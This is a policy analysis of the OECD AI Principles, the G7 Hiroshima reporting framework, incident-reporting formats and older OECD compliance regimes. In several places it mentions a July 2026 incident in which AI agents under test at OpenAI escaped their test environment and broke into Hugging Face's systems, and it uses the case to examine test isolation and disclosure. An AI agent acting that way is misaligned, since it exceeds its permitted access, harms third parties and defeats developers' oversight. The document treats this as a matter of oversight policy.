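The OECD AI Principles contain very little that one government would need to verify in another, which has made them easy to accept. Nine non-member states appear to have adhered to them, and China accepted a G20 text drawn from them. Their influence is clearest in the definitions and national strategies that governments have written since 2019. There is much less evidence that they have changed how companies test or secure AI systems.

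### Drafting and contents

The OECD's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group, and more than 50 people from governments, companies, universities and trade unions joined it. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the OECD. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania signed up alongside the 36 countries that were then members.

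The Recommendation that contains the Principles has two parts. The first sets out five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active role in building or running an AI system. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation promise to promote and implement these principles, but it only calls on companies to follow them. The Council expanded all five in May 2024.

| Principle | What it asks for | Main addition in 2024 |
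|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | AI that benefits people and the planet | Environmental sustainability |
| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Fairness, privacy and human oversight | Misinformation, and deliberate or accidental misuse |
| Transparency and explainability | Information that lets people understand and challenge a system's output | More detail on what to disclose |
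| Robustness, security and safety | Systems that pose no unreasonable risk | Ways to override, repair or shut down a harmful system |
| Accountability | Organisations that answer for their systems | Fuller wording on risk management, including work with suppliers |

The second part gives governments five recommendations, which are to invest in research, develop the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, write flexible rules that work alongside those of other countries, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally.

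An earlier revision, in November 2023, changed only the definition of an AI system. The new definition covers systems with implicit as well as explicit objectives, and it adds "content" to the listed outputs. The older definition listed only predictions, recommendations and decisions, which left room to argue that the Principles did not apply to a chatbot that writes essays.

### What the safety principle requires

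Under the safety principle, AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. Under a more concrete provision added in 2024, people should be able to make sure a system is "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The accountability principle adds that AI actors should manage risk systematically in every phase of a system's life. Since testing is one of those phases, this is probably the closest the Principles come to recommending safety tests.

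The OECD AI Principles set no threshold for unreasonable risk, no role for outside evaluators and no duty to report accidents. Mechanisms for shutting a system down need to exist only "as appropriate".

The Principles leave room for disagreement over cases such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A critic could say that OpenAI's agents posed an unreasonable security risk and that the company should have been able to stop them sooner. OpenAI could reply that nobody can test such agents without accepting some risk. The United States has adhered to the Principles, but they neither oblige it to investigate nor give any OECD body the power to decide who is right.

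### Who has adhered

By December 2023 the Principles had 46 adherents, according to the OECD's five-year review of the Recommendation (OECD, 2024). These were the 38 OECD members and eight other states: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. When the OECD announced the revised text in May 2024, it counted 47 adherents, including the European Union (OECD, 2024).

Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) describes it as one of 10 adherents from outside the OECD. That figure fits if it includes the EU, and would bring the total number of adherents to 48. An OECD overview page still gives 47, probably because nobody has updated the number since 2024.

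China is not on these lists. Of the OECD's five Key Partners, only Brazil is.

Many of the non-members had a reason to adhere that had little to do with AI, which was that they wanted to join the OECD. Colombia and Costa Rica signed in 2019 and have since joined. Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania became candidates in 2022, and Ukraine also hopes to become a member. A government seeking membership has good reason to accept the organisation's existing texts, whatever it thinks of each one. Five of the nine adherents still outside the OECD were therefore working towards membership, at least in part. China has no comparable incentive, so their example is a poor guide to what it would do. Egypt, Malta, Saudi Arabia and Singapore are better evidence that the Principles appeal to governments that are not candidates.

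### The G20 text

In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted the Recommendation, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it. The G20 acts by consensus, so China had to accept the text, and it did so without adhering to the Recommendation itself. The OECD's review describes the principles as "endorsed" by the leaders, but the background note to the Recommendation uses the weaker "welcomed".

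China's acceptance of the principles at the G20 is some of the best evidence that a change of forum can overcome an objection to who wrote the rules. China had a seat at the G20 but no vote when the OECD adopted its version. The United States and China accepted the same text during a trade war, so rivalry alone did not prevent agreement. The first Trump administration could have blocked the Recommendation at the OECD a month earlier but did not.

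But agreeing required very little of either government. The Osaka text also came before the chip controls of the 2020s and before either government had much reason to worry about frontier models. A detailed testing standard taking the same route from the OECD to the G20 would probably meet more resistance.

### The definition of an AI system

The OECD's definition of an AI system has entered binding law. According to the OECD's review, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the November 2023 version. The OECD also says the United States and the UN, among others, use its definition, or its account of an AI system's lifecycle, in legislation or guidance. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical guidance for industry, uses a related OECD scheme for classifying AI systems.

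A law's definition of AI determines which systems it covers. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and the OECD largely wrote the definition it uses. A Chinese developer with European customers therefore has to work out whether its product meets that definition, whether or not the Chinese government consents.

However, a shared definition does not create a shared safety standard. Two countries could define an AI system identically, while one requires a year of testing and the other requires none. The common wording mainly helps companies see which rules apply to them and helps governments compare their laws.

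### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to run research and pilot projects with experts from governments, companies and universities. GPAI began work in June 2020, hosted at the OECD, and the two organizations merged their work on AI in July 2024. The OECD reports that the combined partnership had 44 member countries, made up of the OECD's own members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The EU also takes part. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, and Egypt has joined since, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad.

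GPAI, which does not include China, lets the OECD work with governments that have not formally accepted its AI Principles. Three of its members, India, Senegal and Serbia, were not among the adherents the OECD listed in December 2023. India is the most important of the three because it is a large AI market and has stayed on good terms with both camps.

GPAI can spread the Principles by giving officials from different countries regular reasons to meet and compare policies. It cannot require governments to do anything, and membership is a poor guide to a government's safety rules.

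### The policy database, toolkit and Index

Since 2020 the OECD has run a public database of national AI policies. Twice a year it invites officials in each participating country to report new policies, along with details such as budgets and target groups. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions.

A ministry planning a law can use the database to see what other governments have tried. The database is less useful for measuring effort, because governments choose what to submit. Saudi Arabia says it has contributed more than 60 policies, the third-highest number in the world (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join Global AI Partnership*, 2026). A country whose only policy is a strict law on frontier models would have a much shorter entry.

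In February 2026 the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, promised a toolkit of good practices from around the world (transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, 2026). By December it was online, and OECD posts such as *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* linked to it. The toolkit helps officials map their existing policies, choose priorities and find examples.

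Cormann also announced the OECD.AI Index, which the OECD had released the day before his speech. According to its technical paper (OECD, 2026), the Index combines 28 indicators, grouped under the five recommendations for governments. Statisticians estimate missing values, convert the indicators to a common scale, weight each one and add up the results.

The weights can greatly affect how countries compare. Suppose one country scores 90 on research and 30 on rules, while another scores 40 and 80. With equal weights, both get 60. If research counts for 60% of the total, the first gets 66 and the second 56.

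The OECD publishes the Index's results by component and country, but warns that the Index is not a ranking or an absolute measure of how far a country has implemented the Recommendation. It updates the Index every year and advises caution when comparing years, because the indicators may change.

For a safety standard, the Index's main limitation is that it follows the recommendations to governments and has no separate component for the safety principle. A country could score well by funding research, building data centres and training workers even if its developers skipped safety tests. The Index also covers only OECD members so far, leaving out all the non-member adherents. In an earlier version of its *AI Index* page, the OECD set the goal of including as many countries as possible and informing the 2024 review of the Principles, but the Index appeared almost two years after that review.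 The OECD says it hopes to add the non-member adherents as comparable data become available.

### Guidance for companies

In the 2024 review, governments asked the OECD for practical help, including guidance on due diligence for AI. Two OECD committees approved that guidance in January 2026, and the OECD published it in February as *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD (2026)).

Due diligence here means a company looks for harm it might cause or contribute to, acts to prevent it, checks whether its measures worked, and tells others what it did. It extends to suppliers and customers. For example, a bank that buys a model to screen loan applications would ask the developer how it had tested the model for bias, and would also check its own decisions. The 2024 revision of the Principles had already recommended that organisations work with suppliers and users in this way.

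The guidance may reach China more easily than the Recommendation, because a Chinese company can follow the guidance to reassure a foreign customer without its government adhering to anything. But it is voluntary, and a company with no such customers has little commercial reason to use it. The OECD also collects public reports from companies that apply the G7's Hiroshima code.

### Did the Principles change what governments do?

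The OECD's review concludes that adherents are implementing the Recommendation. In 2017 only a few countries had national AI strategies, but by early 2024, 41 adherents had one and three more were writing theirs. Most of these strategies share themes with the Principles, such as fairness, research funding and skills.

This counts as compliance, but it does not show that the Principles caused the conduct. Governments had many other reasons to write AI strategies in those years, including commercial rivalry and, from late 2022, the release of ChatGPT. Canada and China both published strategies in 2017, before the OECD had formed its group of experts.

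In the database, adherents and the EU had reported 850 initiatives, or about 18 each, while the other 23 jurisdictions had reported 170, or about seven each. But adherents are mostly richer and have larger governments and more reason to report to the OECD, so the gap is weak evidence of the effect of adhering.

Individual cases are more informative.

| Case | Sign of OECD influence | Reason to doubt that it changed much |
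|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Act uses the OECD's definition | The EU had proposed the law before the OECD revised the definition |
| Italy, Lithuania, South Korea, Türkiye | Each says its national strategy draws on the Principles | Many other countries were writing strategies too |
| Denmark, Ireland | Both put the Principles into guidelines for the public sector | Guidelines for officials do not bind AI developers |
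| Egypt | It is working with the OECD on a strategy | It already had one |
| Saudi Arabia | It adhered and then joined GPAI | It had probably written most of its AI policies before adhering |

The EU case is the strongest evidence that the OECD influenced the wording of other laws, because the EU's definition is nearly a copy of the OECD's, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the EU would almost certainly have passed an AI law without it, using some other definition.

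Egypt shows how continuing contact with the OECD might matter more than the text of the Principles. It adhered in 2021, and Elbalad reports that the second version of its national strategy, for 2025–2030, reflects that commitment. *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Egypt's planning minister described "intensive cooperation" with the OECD on formulating a strategy. If OECD staff help draft a policy, they can influence details that the Principles leave out, though their involvement would not prove that the policy made AI systems safer.

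Saudi Arabia, by contrast, had contributed over 60 policies within eight months of adhering. It can hardly have written all of them in that time, so adhering probably gave it a reason to report what it was already doing.

The review also has weaknesses as evidence. The OECD was assessing its own work, mostly from what governments told it. Most adherents reported positive results and a few were neutral, but officials would find it awkward to call their own government's commitment useless. The chart of opportunities that adherents see in advanced AI rests on only 17 replies, and the matching chart of risks on only seven. According to the review, governments rarely monitor and evaluate their own AI strategies, so there is little independent evidence.

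A better test would compare how policies changed after countries adhered with how they changed in similar countries that did not. It would also measure company conduct, such as whether developers in adhering countries ran more safety tests. The OECD has not published such a test, and one would be difficult to run now that nearly every rich country has adhered.

### Is the text too vague to breach?

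Almost any government could claim to follow the Principles. The 2024 revision put the rule of law, human rights and democratic values into the heading of the second principle, which had previously referred to "human-centred values and fairness". Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, adhered the next year, so it either did not expect anyone to hold it to those words or read them very loosely.

Some adherents have made a milder version of the same complaint. They told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning broad principles into practical measures, and several wanted technical standards and certification. One said more work might be needed to assess how effective the Principles were, particularly against risks from frontier systems.

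The OECD says in its defence that it aimed for a text flexible enough to last, and the Principles did need only fairly modest changes after generative AI arrived. A treaty on the image-recognition systems of 2019 would have needed rewriting by 2023. The organisation can also put the detail elsewhere, as it has with the due diligence guidance and a catalogue of more than 700 tools and measures for trustworthy AI.

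This is a good defence of the Principles as a common vocabulary and a starting point for national policy, but a weaker one of them as a safety standard, because the detailed tools are optional and adhering does not commit a government to using any of them. A government would probably have to do something extreme, such as forbidding developers to include a shutdown mechanism, before everyone agreed that it had breached the safety principle. As Downs and colleagues argued about treaties, a high rate of compliance with undemanding rules is little evidence of cooperation.

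Infrequent reviews make this worse. The committee's next report to the Council is due within five years of the 2024 revision, so it may not come until 2029, and later reports may be ten years apart. If the length of tasks AI agents can handle keeps doubling every four to seven months, it would double another four to seven times between December 2026 and a report in May 2029. The database and the Index are updated more often, but they do not cover whether particular systems are safe.

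### Can a club of mostly rich states speak for everyone?

The 48 adherents include 47 of the UN's 193 member states, and Egypt is the only one in Africa. China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria have not adhered, so most of the world's people live under governments that have never formally accepted the OECD text. Yao's warning about poorer countries becoming "rule adopters" applies fairly well here, since a non-member that adheres accepts a text that others have already approved.

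The OECD can reply that its text is open to any government, that six non-members accepted it on the first day, and that the G20 version has the support of China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Elbalad describes GPAI as letting countries work together on an equal footing. Nobody has to follow the Principles, so it is also hard to see them as imposed by rich countries.

These replies show that outsiders can take part, but not that they have equal power. The OECD says adherents updated the Principles in 2024, but the decision formally belonged to its Council, where non-members have no vote. Brazil, a non-member, could comment on a change but not block it, while Luxembourg, a member, could do both. The text's voluntary status is also less reassuring once its wording enters laws like the AI Act, which foreign companies must obey to sell in the EU.

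At the G20 summit in Osaka, China and the other members accepted principles based on the 2019 OECD text. China has therefore not agreed, at least by that route, to the later provision on overriding or shutting down harmful systems, which is arguably the most useful part of the Principles for frontier AI. To get China's formal support for that provision, the OECD's members would have to take the newer wording back to the G20 or persuade China to adhere to the OECD Principles directly.

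## How the OECD gets companies to report on AI safety

Governments adhere to the OECD AI Principles, but companies decide how to test a model and who sees the results. The OECD runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire based on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, to get companies to explain those decisions. Companies answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers without checking their accuracy. By 19 November 2026, it had published 60 reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had reported in both 2025 and 2026.

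### From the G7 code to a questionnaire

The code asks developers to take 11 actions. CAIDP summarises them as risk identification, monitoring for vulnerabilities after release, public reporting, information sharing, risk management policies, security controls, ways to trace AI-generated content, safety research, work on global challenges, technical standards, and safeguards on data inputs.

The code included no way to tell which companies followed it. G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024 asked the OECD to find one. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society groups, and tested it with 20 organisations between 9 July and 6 September. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), these organisations came from 10 countries, including Denmark, Israel and Switzerland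 but not France or Italy, although Italy chaired the G7 that year.

The framework opened in February 2025 with 39 questions in seven parts.

| Part | Example of a question, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | How do you test whether a model is fit to leave development? |
| 2. Risk management and information security | When do you test in secure environments, and how? |
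| 3. Transparency reporting | Do you publish documents on what your systems can and cannot do? |
| 4. Governance and incident management | Do you report incidents publicly? |
| 5. Content authentication | Do you label or watermark AI-generated content? |
| 6. Research and investment | What safety research do you support? |
| 7. Human and global interests | Do you support digital literacy? |

Parts 1, 2 and 4 matter most for safety, but a company could complete the form by writing ten pages on digital literacy and only two lines on dangerous capabilities.

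### What the OECD checks

A report goes through five steps under the OECD's rules:

1. The organisation answers every question and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
2. The OECD Secretariat checks that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links work. It does not assess the substance.
3. The OECD publishes the report in full on its website.
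4. If the organisation has also committed to the code, the OECD lists it under the Hiroshima brand, with its name and logo.
5. The organisation reports again within 12 months.

The OECD can request more information between reports, including supporting material that it will not publish. It says a listing neither endorses a company's practices nor certifies that the company complies with the code.

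The OECD may remove an organisation from the list for being based in an ineligible place, missing the yearly deadline or ignoring a request for more information. It may also do so if it finds the organisation gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its own report. Only this last ground concerns safety, and the OECD would probably learn of such a problem only through a journalist, a whistleblower or a public accident.

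The rule also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that wrote "no model under test can reach the internet" could lose its listing after a single escape, but a statement like "we take the security of our tests seriously" would be very hard to prove false.

### Could a Chinese company take part?

An organisation can report only if it is based in a jurisdiction that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so a company based there cannot report, even if it follows the code fully. The rules do not define "based", so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore or France might qualify.

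The Chinese government could make its companies eligible by adhering to the Recommendation. The questionnaire is public, so a Chinese developer could also publish its answers on its own website. The OECD would not list them, but they would be no less verified than OpenAI's.

The conditions also exclude companies from some friendlier countries. Japan launched a Friends Group for governments that support the Hiroshima process in May 2024, and it had 66 countries and regions by March 2026. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that companies from 13 Friends Group countries could not report, although EU membership might qualify those from three of the countries (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus). At least five of the 13 (Brunei, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and Vietnam) have since signed the agreement founding WAICO. There is no sign that the exclusion led them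 to sign, but it is odd for the G7 to exclude companies from countries whose governments had endorsed its code.

Bogen and colleagues recommend admitting companies from every Friends Group country. That would not help Chinese companies, since China was not in the group when the recommendation was made. Opening the framework to any organisation that commits to the code would let Chinese companies join, with little downside for the OECD, since being listed is not a certification.

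### Who has reported

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that committed to reporting when the framework launched in February 2025. All 13 reported that year, though Amazon's report appeared only on 31 October, more than six months after the deadline. The OECD published 25 reports in 2025, nine from Japan and seven from the United States.

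On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, with simpler questions for small firms and new ones about AI agents. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a post from 23 November, counts 31 reports submitted between June and September, and four more appeared in the first three weeks of November.

The total overstates how many of the organisations that pledged have reported. Comparing the OECD's lists of reports and pledges suggests that only about 20 of some 55 pledgers had a report online by 19 November. The other 15 or so reports came from organisations that had not publicly pledged, including Anthropic, Hitachi and the Japanese telecoms group NTT.

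Some of the missing reports may simply be late. The OECD first asked for submissions for its next analysis by 1 September but now accepts them until 15 January 2027. Many of the companies that pledged seem to be small French firms that signed up around the time of a launch event in Paris, and they may lack the staff to answer dozens of questions. A lack of staff is a less convincing explanation for Amazon and SoftBank, which both reported in 2025.

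| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Pledged for version 2.0 | Reported under version 2.0 by 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably (unconfirmed) | Probably (unconfirmed) |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |
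| DeepSeek, Moonshot | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |

Most of the leading Western developers have reported at least once, but Meta and xAI have not. Their absence is more informative than a small start-up's would be, because both build advanced models and have the resources to write a report. Companies don't have to explain why they did not take part, so it is hard to know whether these two object to the framework or just see no benefit in it.

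Companies do not seem to worry much about the yearly deadline. By 19 November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had gone more than 12 months without a new report. OpenAI and Microsoft also took more than a year to report again, though the OECD was revising the questionnaire for part of that time.

Hosting the launch may have helped recruit French organisations. None reported in 2025, but nine of the 31 reports from June to September 2026 were French. France also chaired the G7 in 2026. No British or Italian organisation has reported in either year, although both countries belong to the G7.

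### One answer from OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a good example because later events tested one of its answers. The OECD asked when and how OpenAI tested its systems in secure environments. OpenAI replied in April 2025 that it used such environments for "certain types of testing".

| What a reader might want to know | What OpenAI's answer contains |
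|---|---|
| Does OpenAI have secure test environments? | Yes, it says they meet high security standards |
| When does it use them? | Particularly for unreleased models, sensitive data and attack exercises that need a controlled setting |
| How does it secure them? | Access for approved users only, logs and monitoring |
| Can a system under test reach the internet? | Nothing |
| How much testing happens elsewhere? | Nothing |
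| Has anyone outside OpenAI checked? | Nothing |

Fifteen months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's answer may still have been true, since the company never claimed to run every test in a secure environment or to cut its test systems off from the internet. The controls it listed were mostly about who could access its systems and what they did there. A reader would have learned almost nothing about whether agents could get out, and the OECD would struggle to show that OpenAI's actions had contradicted its report.

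Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains even less on this point. Its whole answer is a link to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, and most of its other answers take the same form. Anthropic can change the hub at any time and has done so. *Voluntary Commitments*, part of the hub, now mentions compliance with SB 53, a California law that did not exist in April 2025. A reader who follows the links today may therefore not see what Anthropic was telling the OECD at the time.

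OpenAI was much more specific elsewhere. It wrote that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, had tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its release. It also named outside bodies that had examined its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes. Those bodies could contradict OpenAI if it misdescribed their work, which makes this answer more credible than the one about secure environments.

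The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* would produce a better answer to the question about testing because it lists 15 security measures for companies to tick, including network isolation and restrictions on outbound internet access. If a company ticked both and its agent then broke into another company over the internet during a test, readers would know that a stated control had failed or was missing from that test. But companies can still skip the list and describe their approach "more generally" under "other".

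### What the reports show together

In September 2025, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 reports. In a press release reposted by EACCNY as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, the OECD said leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The analysis could only show that companies reported such steps, because neither the OECD nor anyone else had checked them.

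Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 of the 2025 reports, ran a survey that received 110 responses, and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models, so readers could rarely compare the reports directly. Most organisations did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. Many described safety tests, but few gave results or error rates.

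The same study found that some developers under heavy public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on links to documents they had already published. This was partly because the questionnaire often required companies to report whether they did something but not how. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered only "yes" to a question about using incident reports to identify risks.

(Google, Microsoft and Amazon all give money to the Brookings Institution, which published the study, and one of its authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. It is not obviously soft on any of them, but its authors do call the framework a significant advance.)

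Version 2.0 at least makes it possible to count practices. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Twenty of them described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explained how they handled agents in their wider risk management. Only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent could reach, rather than the model alone.

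The last figure is probably the most useful in any of the OECD's publications on the framework. An agent's ability to cause harm depends heavily on what it can connect to, so a company that tests only the model may miss the main danger. One business with fewer than ten employees reported that it checks each AI tool for what it "could do without human action", so larger companies have little excuse not to do the same.

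But the 31 organisations volunteered to report, so their practices may be better than average. Suppose 100 companies build or use agents, including the 26 that reported. Eight of the 26, or 31%, assess the whole system. The true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the other 74 does so, to 82%, if all of them do, and the reports provide no way to narrow that range. Each organisation also counts equally, whether it is OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP or a Korean preparatory school, although an accident at OpenAI could do far more damage.

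### Does publication put pressure on companies?

The strongest argument for the framework may be its effect inside companies. To answer its questions, staff have to find out who is responsible for each risk and whether the company has a policy on it. Bogen and colleagues report that this can expose gaps and bring scattered policies together. A company can benefit even if nobody reads its report, although one with good internal controls would gain less.

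Competitors can also learn from one another, and customers can compare suppliers. A hospital buying an AI system could check whether the developer restricts internet access during tests, and ask why if the developer left that answer blank. Goldman (2026) argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that a common framework helps when countries' rules differ. Goldman is the chief ethics officer of Salesforce, which has reported twice. Because Salesforce sells to large organisations, it has more to gain from looking trustworthy than a company whose customers never ask about safety.

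There is little evidence yet that customers or investors act on the reports. In the survey by Bogen and colleagues, about half the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in any detail. The researchers had recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels on related topics, so the general public probably knows even less.

Companies can also get much of the publicity before they disclose anything. On 29 May 2026, OpenText (2026) announced in a press release that it had joined the framework, which it described as the mechanism by which organisations "demonstrate alignment" with the G7 code. The OECD published OpenText's report four months later. A customer who read only the press release could easily have mistaken participation for certification.

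Scoring companies' answers would discourage vague ones. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) already score developers' other disclosures. OpenAI had written that the training data for two of its models came from the public internet, business partners, users and its own trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave that text a zero on how the company acquired its data. The OECD would have accepted the same answer as complete. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking or scoring the Hiroshima reports, people they consulted objected, according to Bogen and colleagues. Companies that expect a low score would naturally object, but scoring might also put off some of the volunteers the framework depends on.

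Bogen and colleagues prefer milder changes. They want companies to state which parts of a report an outside auditor checked, who the auditor was and what they found. They also suggest that governments and large buyers consider good reports when awarding contracts. These two changes should be made together, because companies would have more to gain by exaggerating if a report could win them a contract, and at present almost nobody would notice.

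The G7 could also apply pressure, but its recent backing has been mild. At their 2025 summit in Canada, the leaders set out a plan that aimed mainly to get more businesses to adopt AI and used the Hiroshima process as the basis for building trust. That December, G7 ministers recognised "the interest in its continued uptake". CAIDP had urged the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law. Some jurisdictions now have binding disclosure laws of their own.

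The reports are therefore useful mainly as a record of what companies were willing to claim. They give a government little basis for trusting that a foreign developer is safe, and none come from developers based in China. They also do little to meet the earlier condition for deterring cheating, because a company that cheats is unlikely to be caught and would lose little if it were.

### A common format for incident reports

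A yearly questionnaire is too slow for reporting accidents. If an AI agent breaks into one company's network, other companies need to know within days how it got in. The OECD released a separate framework for reporting incidents in early 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the framework as a step towards compatible incident reports worldwide, which would help officials identify high-risk systems and manage risks as they arise.

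A common format makes incidents easier to compare and add up across countries. Without one, one regulator might file an incident under "cyberattack" and another might file a related one under "software fault", and neither would notice that the same model had caused both. But the format does not oblige anyone to report. It is unclear which governments and companies use it, so there is no good evidence yet that it has changed what they disclose.

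*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven choices that designers of any reporting system have to make. The options below are examples for an AI agent that escapes its test environment.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Warn possible victims within hours | Learn lessons over several years |
| Who reports, and to whom | The developer tells its own government | The victim tells an international body |
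| Type of incident | Security breaches only | Violations of rights as well |
| How far the risk has materialised | Actual harm only | Near misses too |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | A legal duty, with fines |
| Anonymity | The report names whoever submitted it | Only the recipient knows |
| What happens next | The recipient publishes a summary | The recipient investigates |

A shared format can specify which types of incidents and details to record, but governments would still have to decide whether and how to enforce reporting, and what happens after a company reports. These decisions are politically harder because they determine whether a company can avoid reporting and what it risks if it does report.

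The definition of an incident also determines whether near misses count. ITU describes an AI incident as something that directly or indirectly leads to harm, while Wei and Heim also count events that could have caused harm. The break-in at Hugging Face meets both definitions, but an agent that escapes its test and gets no further than the company's own firewall meets only Wei and Heim's. The OECD pays some attention to such cases, since its public monitor covers AI "hazards" as well as incidents.

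Version 2.0 of the questionnaire loosely connects the two systems. Companies have to state whether they receive or share incident reports and with whom, and the form lists the OECD's incident site as an example of a recipient. It does not require companies to list the incidents they had that year, so a company can truthfully tick the box for public authorities without disclosing a particular escape. Readers would probably learn more about safety from such a list than from the answers to several of the existing questions, though some companies would stop volunteering to report if they had to provide it.

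## How other OECD-linked rules have won compliance from outsiders

A company that ignores the Hiroshima reporting framework loses almost nothing. Four older regimes that the OECD runs or hosts, on chemical testing, bribery, money laundering and company tax, are harder to ignore and suggest what the OECD could do for AI. China belongs to the money-laundering body and has agreed to the tax regime, but it has stayed outside the other two.

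### Mutual Acceptance of Data

Before a company can sell a new pesticide, it has to give regulators test results showing how poisonous the product is. Without an agreement, each country could require the company to repeat the same tests. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, participating countries must accept a test done in any other participating country if the laboratory used OECD test methods and followed OECD quality rules known as Good Laboratory Practice. Each regulator still decides whether the results justify approving the pesticide.

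The Mutual Acceptance of Data system for chemical safety tests rests on a binding 1981 Council Decision and has been open to non-members since 1997, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021). Each government inspects its own laboratories, and foreign experts then evaluate its inspection programme. Other countries have to accept a country's data only if its programme has passed, and this condition applies to OECD members too.

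A non-member starts as a provisional adherent. It must accept data from countries that have passed an evaluation, but they need not accept its data until it passes too. JD Supra's *China in Talks to Join the OECD System* explains that teams from three OECD governments evaluate the newcomer's programme on site, and that a country which passes can join with the same rights and obligations as a member. The quickest way for a newcomer to get its own data accepted is therefore to train better inspectors. The OECD lists seven non-members that have become full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

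The OECD credits its Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system with saving around €309 million a year and reducing animal testing. But the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* gives almost the same figure for the savings from all of its work on chemicals, so MAD's own share may be smaller. Neither estimate measures whether chemicals have become safer.

China is not one of the seven, though it once seemed to want to join. JD Supra described talks on joining when the OECD had 34 members, which was no later than 2016. Tse, Zhang and Zhou, writing for the trade publication AgroNews, reported that China aimed for full adherence and that its pesticide institute had arranged training and joint inspections with the US Environmental Protection Agency. After an official from the institute spoke at an industry conference in 2017, ChemLinked's *China Pesticide Registration* reported that China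 would no longer accept foreign test data unilaterally. Foreign pesticide companies need Chinese approval to sell in its large market, so China can demand something in return for accepting their tests, whereas Thailand had much less to bargain with.

### The Anti-Bribery Convention

The Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, requires its parties to criminalize bribing foreign officials to win business. The United States had banned such bribes in 1977 and then pressed other countries to do the same, partly out of concern about relative gains, because its companies were losing contracts to competitors that could still pay bribes.

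Governments check one another through peer review. In the first phase, examiners check whether a country's laws meet the convention's terms, and in the second, whether its authorities apply them. Later phases concentrate on enforcement and on whether the country has acted on earlier criticism. Two other parties to the convention supply the lead examiners, who question prosecutors, companies and journalists during a visit. The OECD publishes the report, which the country under review can comment on but cannot veto.

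The penalty for a bad report is mostly embarrassment, which can sometimes be enough to secure compliance. In 2006 the United Kingdom dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the defence company BAE Systems. The other parties publicly criticised the decision and, in 2008, Britain's outdated bribery laws. Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2010. Domestic campaigners also wanted the law, so the criticism was only part of the reason it passed.

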